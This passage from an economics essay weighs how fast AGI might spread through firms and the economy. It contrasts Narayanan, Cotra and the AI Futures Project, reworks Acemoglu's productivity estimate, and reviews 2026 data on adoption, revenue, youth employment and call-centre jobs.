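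Software also spreads through equipment people already own. OODA Loop's *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* reports that 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023, while electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. AGI might spread faster still. A firm that already hires remote contractors could send an AGI the same instructions and files, with little redesign. The AGI could write the software that connects it to the firm's records, train the remaining staff and prepare evidence for a regulator. Entrepreneurs could also start firms that rely on AGI from the beginning and have no old routines to change.

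The AI Futures Project goes further and expects superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. This is the weakest part of its reply, because it assumes that officials, courts and voters would go along. The project accepts that factories and robots present more barriers, though it doesn't consider them insurmountable. But its scenario depends mainly on early use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Many of the ordinary barriers don't apply to AI companies, which don't need a regulator's approval to have their own AI write research code for them.

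In her debate with Narayanan, Cotra argues that replacing the last human worker would take a long time, because it would have to wait for the most cautious hospital or law firm, but that the first very large consequences could come much earlier. She worries that companies will use AI almost exclusively for AI research until it is extremely capable, so people outside will see little change and then a great deal within a few years. Narayanan predicts that the effects outside AI companies will be gradual whatever happens inside them. He says he would substantially change his views if he saw evidence of AI companies letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

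He also doubts that AI could be good at running companies in general, since a company succeeds by having an edge over its competitors, and they could use the same AI. This is a good reason to doubt that every AI-run company would make large profits, but it is less relevant to economic disruption, because competition between such companies would still lower prices and displace employees.

### Acemoglu's calculation

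The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated the gain in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and equipment, by multiplying the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy, weighted by their economic value. A study of computer vision suggested that automation would be profitable within ten years for 23% of such tasks, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments, on writing and customer support, gave an average labour saving of 27%. Labour is a little over half of the cost, so the total cost saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.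 He then lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

AGI would change every input except labour's share of costs. The first row of the next table is Acemoglu's estimate, and the other rows use invented values.

| Case | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those that firms automate in ten years | Labour saving per task | Productivity gain over ten years |
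| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| AI can affect more tasks | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Firms automate more of them | 20% | 80% | 27% | 2.3% |
| AI saves more labour | 20% | 23% | 80% | 2.0% |
| AGI with slow adoption | 50% | 23% | 80% | 4.9% |
| AGI with fast adoption | 50% | 80% | 80% | 17% |

Together the changes multiply the gain by 26, though no single one makes it large. The last two rows differ only in adoption, so the dispute between Narayanan and the AI Futures Project accounts for a factor of 3.5. Even a 17% gain over ten years is only about 1.6% a year, far below the explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's models. Acemoglu's method leaves out the main causes of that growth, which are faster research and continued investment in additional AI workers, and it works best for small changes. It is therefore reasonable for estimating the effect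 of modest AI over ten years, but poorly suited to estimating the effect of AGI.

Most later estimates for existing kinds of AI are higher than Acemoglu's. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) repeated his calculation with other published values for the inputs and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. In November 2025 Anthropic analysed 100,000 conversations with its model Claude and estimated that current AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Anthropic assumed that AI would spread throughout the economy within ten years, and it did not count the time people spend checking AI's work after the conversation ends.

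Narayanan's presentation applies the same logic to actual use. By August 2024, about 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. That implies a labour productivity gain of 0.125–0.875%. Even the lower figure is above the yearly average of Acemoglu's ten-year total.

### Adoption, revenue and output in 2026

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people in the United States said they used generative AI in May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms adopt first. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50–60%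 used AI.

Most of this use is limited. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it to help with tasks. Firm surveys don't capture all use, because some employees use AI at firms that haven't officially adopted it.

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than business adoption, partly because existing customers are spending more. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached only $100 billion a year by July, less than 0.1% of world output. If it kept tripling annually, it would reach 1% in late 2028.

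Revenue leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates this benefit from AI at $172 billion a year for US consumers, or about half a percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). GDP doesn't count it, so AI can make people better off without adding to the growth figures. Investment in AI can raise GDP even if AI saves nobody any time. Companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, according to SmarterX, and the part spent on new data centres adds to output. A rise in GDP during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI is making workers more productive. Stanford HAI finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks, but AI has had no large effect on total output so far.

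### Employment and call centres

National employment figures also show little effect. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J. C. Punongbayan cites two assessments from June 2026. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale.

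Young workers may be an exception. A Stanford study of US payroll data up to June found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of their peers in other jobs, mainly because firms were hiring fewer of them. SmarterX reports that the number of software developers in that age group has fallen by about 20% since 2024. The Stanford researchers call their results descriptive, since other causes, such as earlier over-hiring by technology companies, could explain part of the difference. These findings are consistent with Yale's, because young workers in exposed occupations are too few to change the national total much.

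Call centres are a better test, because chatbots can already do much of their work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* found that worldwide call centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. It had declined year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The latest decline was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

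Workers who leave call centres in these countries rarely move into better jobs. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The Philippines appears to contradict this. Its contact centres and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7% rise that brought employment to 1.68 million. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026), quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying AI "is fueling" the industry's expansion.

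Both sets of figures can be right. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, and firms there may be moving work to the Philippines while automating some of it. The Philippine total also includes work other than answering calls, and ends in 2025. AI can also make outsourced staff more attractive to employers. Punongbayan cites a study in which customer support workers resolved 15% more problems an hour with AI's help, and the least experienced gained most. Neither set of figures isolates AI's effect, since wages, trade policy and demand for customer service changed as well.

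The worldwide decline has also been slow so far. If call centre employment kept falling by 5.3% every two and a half years, it would halve in about three decades, though the decline is getting faster. If AI that can hold a conversation has reduced these jobs this slowly, that gives some support to people who expect a long lag.

### How long the lag could be

All these measurements show how quickly firms adopt and use AI that still needs people to supervise it, but AGI would need less supervision and could do part of the adapting itself. Evidence about licensing, construction and chip supply applies to AGI more directly, because those obstacles don't depend on how much supervision an AI needs.

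None of the main participants gives an exact lag, but their arguments imply roughly these.

| View | Implied lag between AGI and large economic change | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Organisations and laws set the pace, however capable AI becomes |
| Cotra | Possibly a few years | AI companies develop a very flexible system before most firms have adapted |
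| AI Futures Project | Months in AI companies, a few years elsewhere, longer for factories | Superintelligence soon follows AGI and helps remove obstacles |

Adoption data give a rough check on these figures. In the late 2025 survey, firms expected the share using AI to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve at that pace, AI would take about six years to go from 5% of firms to 50%, and about ten years to go from 5% to 90%. Electric motors took about 22 years to go from 5% to 50% of factory power, and on the same kind of curve would take 38 years to go from 5% to 90%. The comparison overstates AI's speed, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI in only one function.

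If 5% of firms were using AGI in 2030, half would be using it by about 2036 at the pace firms are adopting current AI, or by about 2052 at the pace of electrification. The earlier date is more plausible for office work that needs no licence, and the later one for work that needs new buildings and machines. Large effects on employment could begin before half of firms adopt AGI, because the biggest employers would probably adopt it first, as they have with current AI.
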